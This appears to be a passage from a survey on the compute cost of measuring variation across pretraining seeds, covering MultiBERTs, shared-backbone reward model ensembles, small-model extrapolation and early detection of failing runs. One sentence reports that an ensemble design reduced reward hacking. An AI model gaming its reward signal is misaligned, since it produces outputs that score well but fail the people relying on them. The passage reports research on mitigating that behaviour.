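Sellam and colleagues estimate that each MultiBERTs run took 1,728 hours on Google's TPU chips, or 43,200 hours for all 25. Magnusson and colleagues report about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors for their pretraining experiments. To save compute, they trained only the largest models to completion with all three seeds, and stopped the second and third runs of the smaller models a quarter of the way through training.

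Measuring the spread between seeds takes much more computation for larger models. Pretraining a model with N weights on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. Magnusson and colleagues used 100 tokens per weight, so each run took roughly 600N² operations. At that ratio, a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much computation per run, and measuring a spread to within about 24% takes ten such runs.

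Methods that need fewer computing resources usually keep most of the pretraining fixed. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward models that share one copy of Google's Gemma, a model with about 2 billion weights. Only the final layer differs between members, so the ensemble has 20,480 trainable weights and takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of 90. But all ten members use the same features and can only weigh them differently, so the ensemble cannot reproduce the differences in features that arise between separate pretraining runs.

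*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other efficient designs for reward model ensembles. One adds a small set of trainable weights throughout the network for each member, and in an earlier comparison this reduced reward hacking more than giving each member a separate final layer. The members still share their pretraining, as did the 80 Qwen2.5 models with partly reset weights. Pretraining seeds caused more disagreement than fine-tuning seeds in T5 and BERT, so ensembles with shared pretraining probably understate how much independently trained models differ.

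Another option is to study small models and extrapolate. In DataDecide, ranking data mixtures by the results of models with 150 million weights predicted the better of two mixtures at 1 billion weights about 80% of the time. This helps in choosing data, but it does not predict how a particular large run will behave, because a small run and a large run with the same seed do not correspond to each other.

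Van der Wal and colleagues used small models to recognise failing runs among larger ones. They described each run by summary statistics of its weights, such as their average size, and used the smaller models to divide training into typical stages. The two failing runs departed from these stages long before their accuracy dropped. However, predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping a failing run at that point would save only about 16% of its compute.
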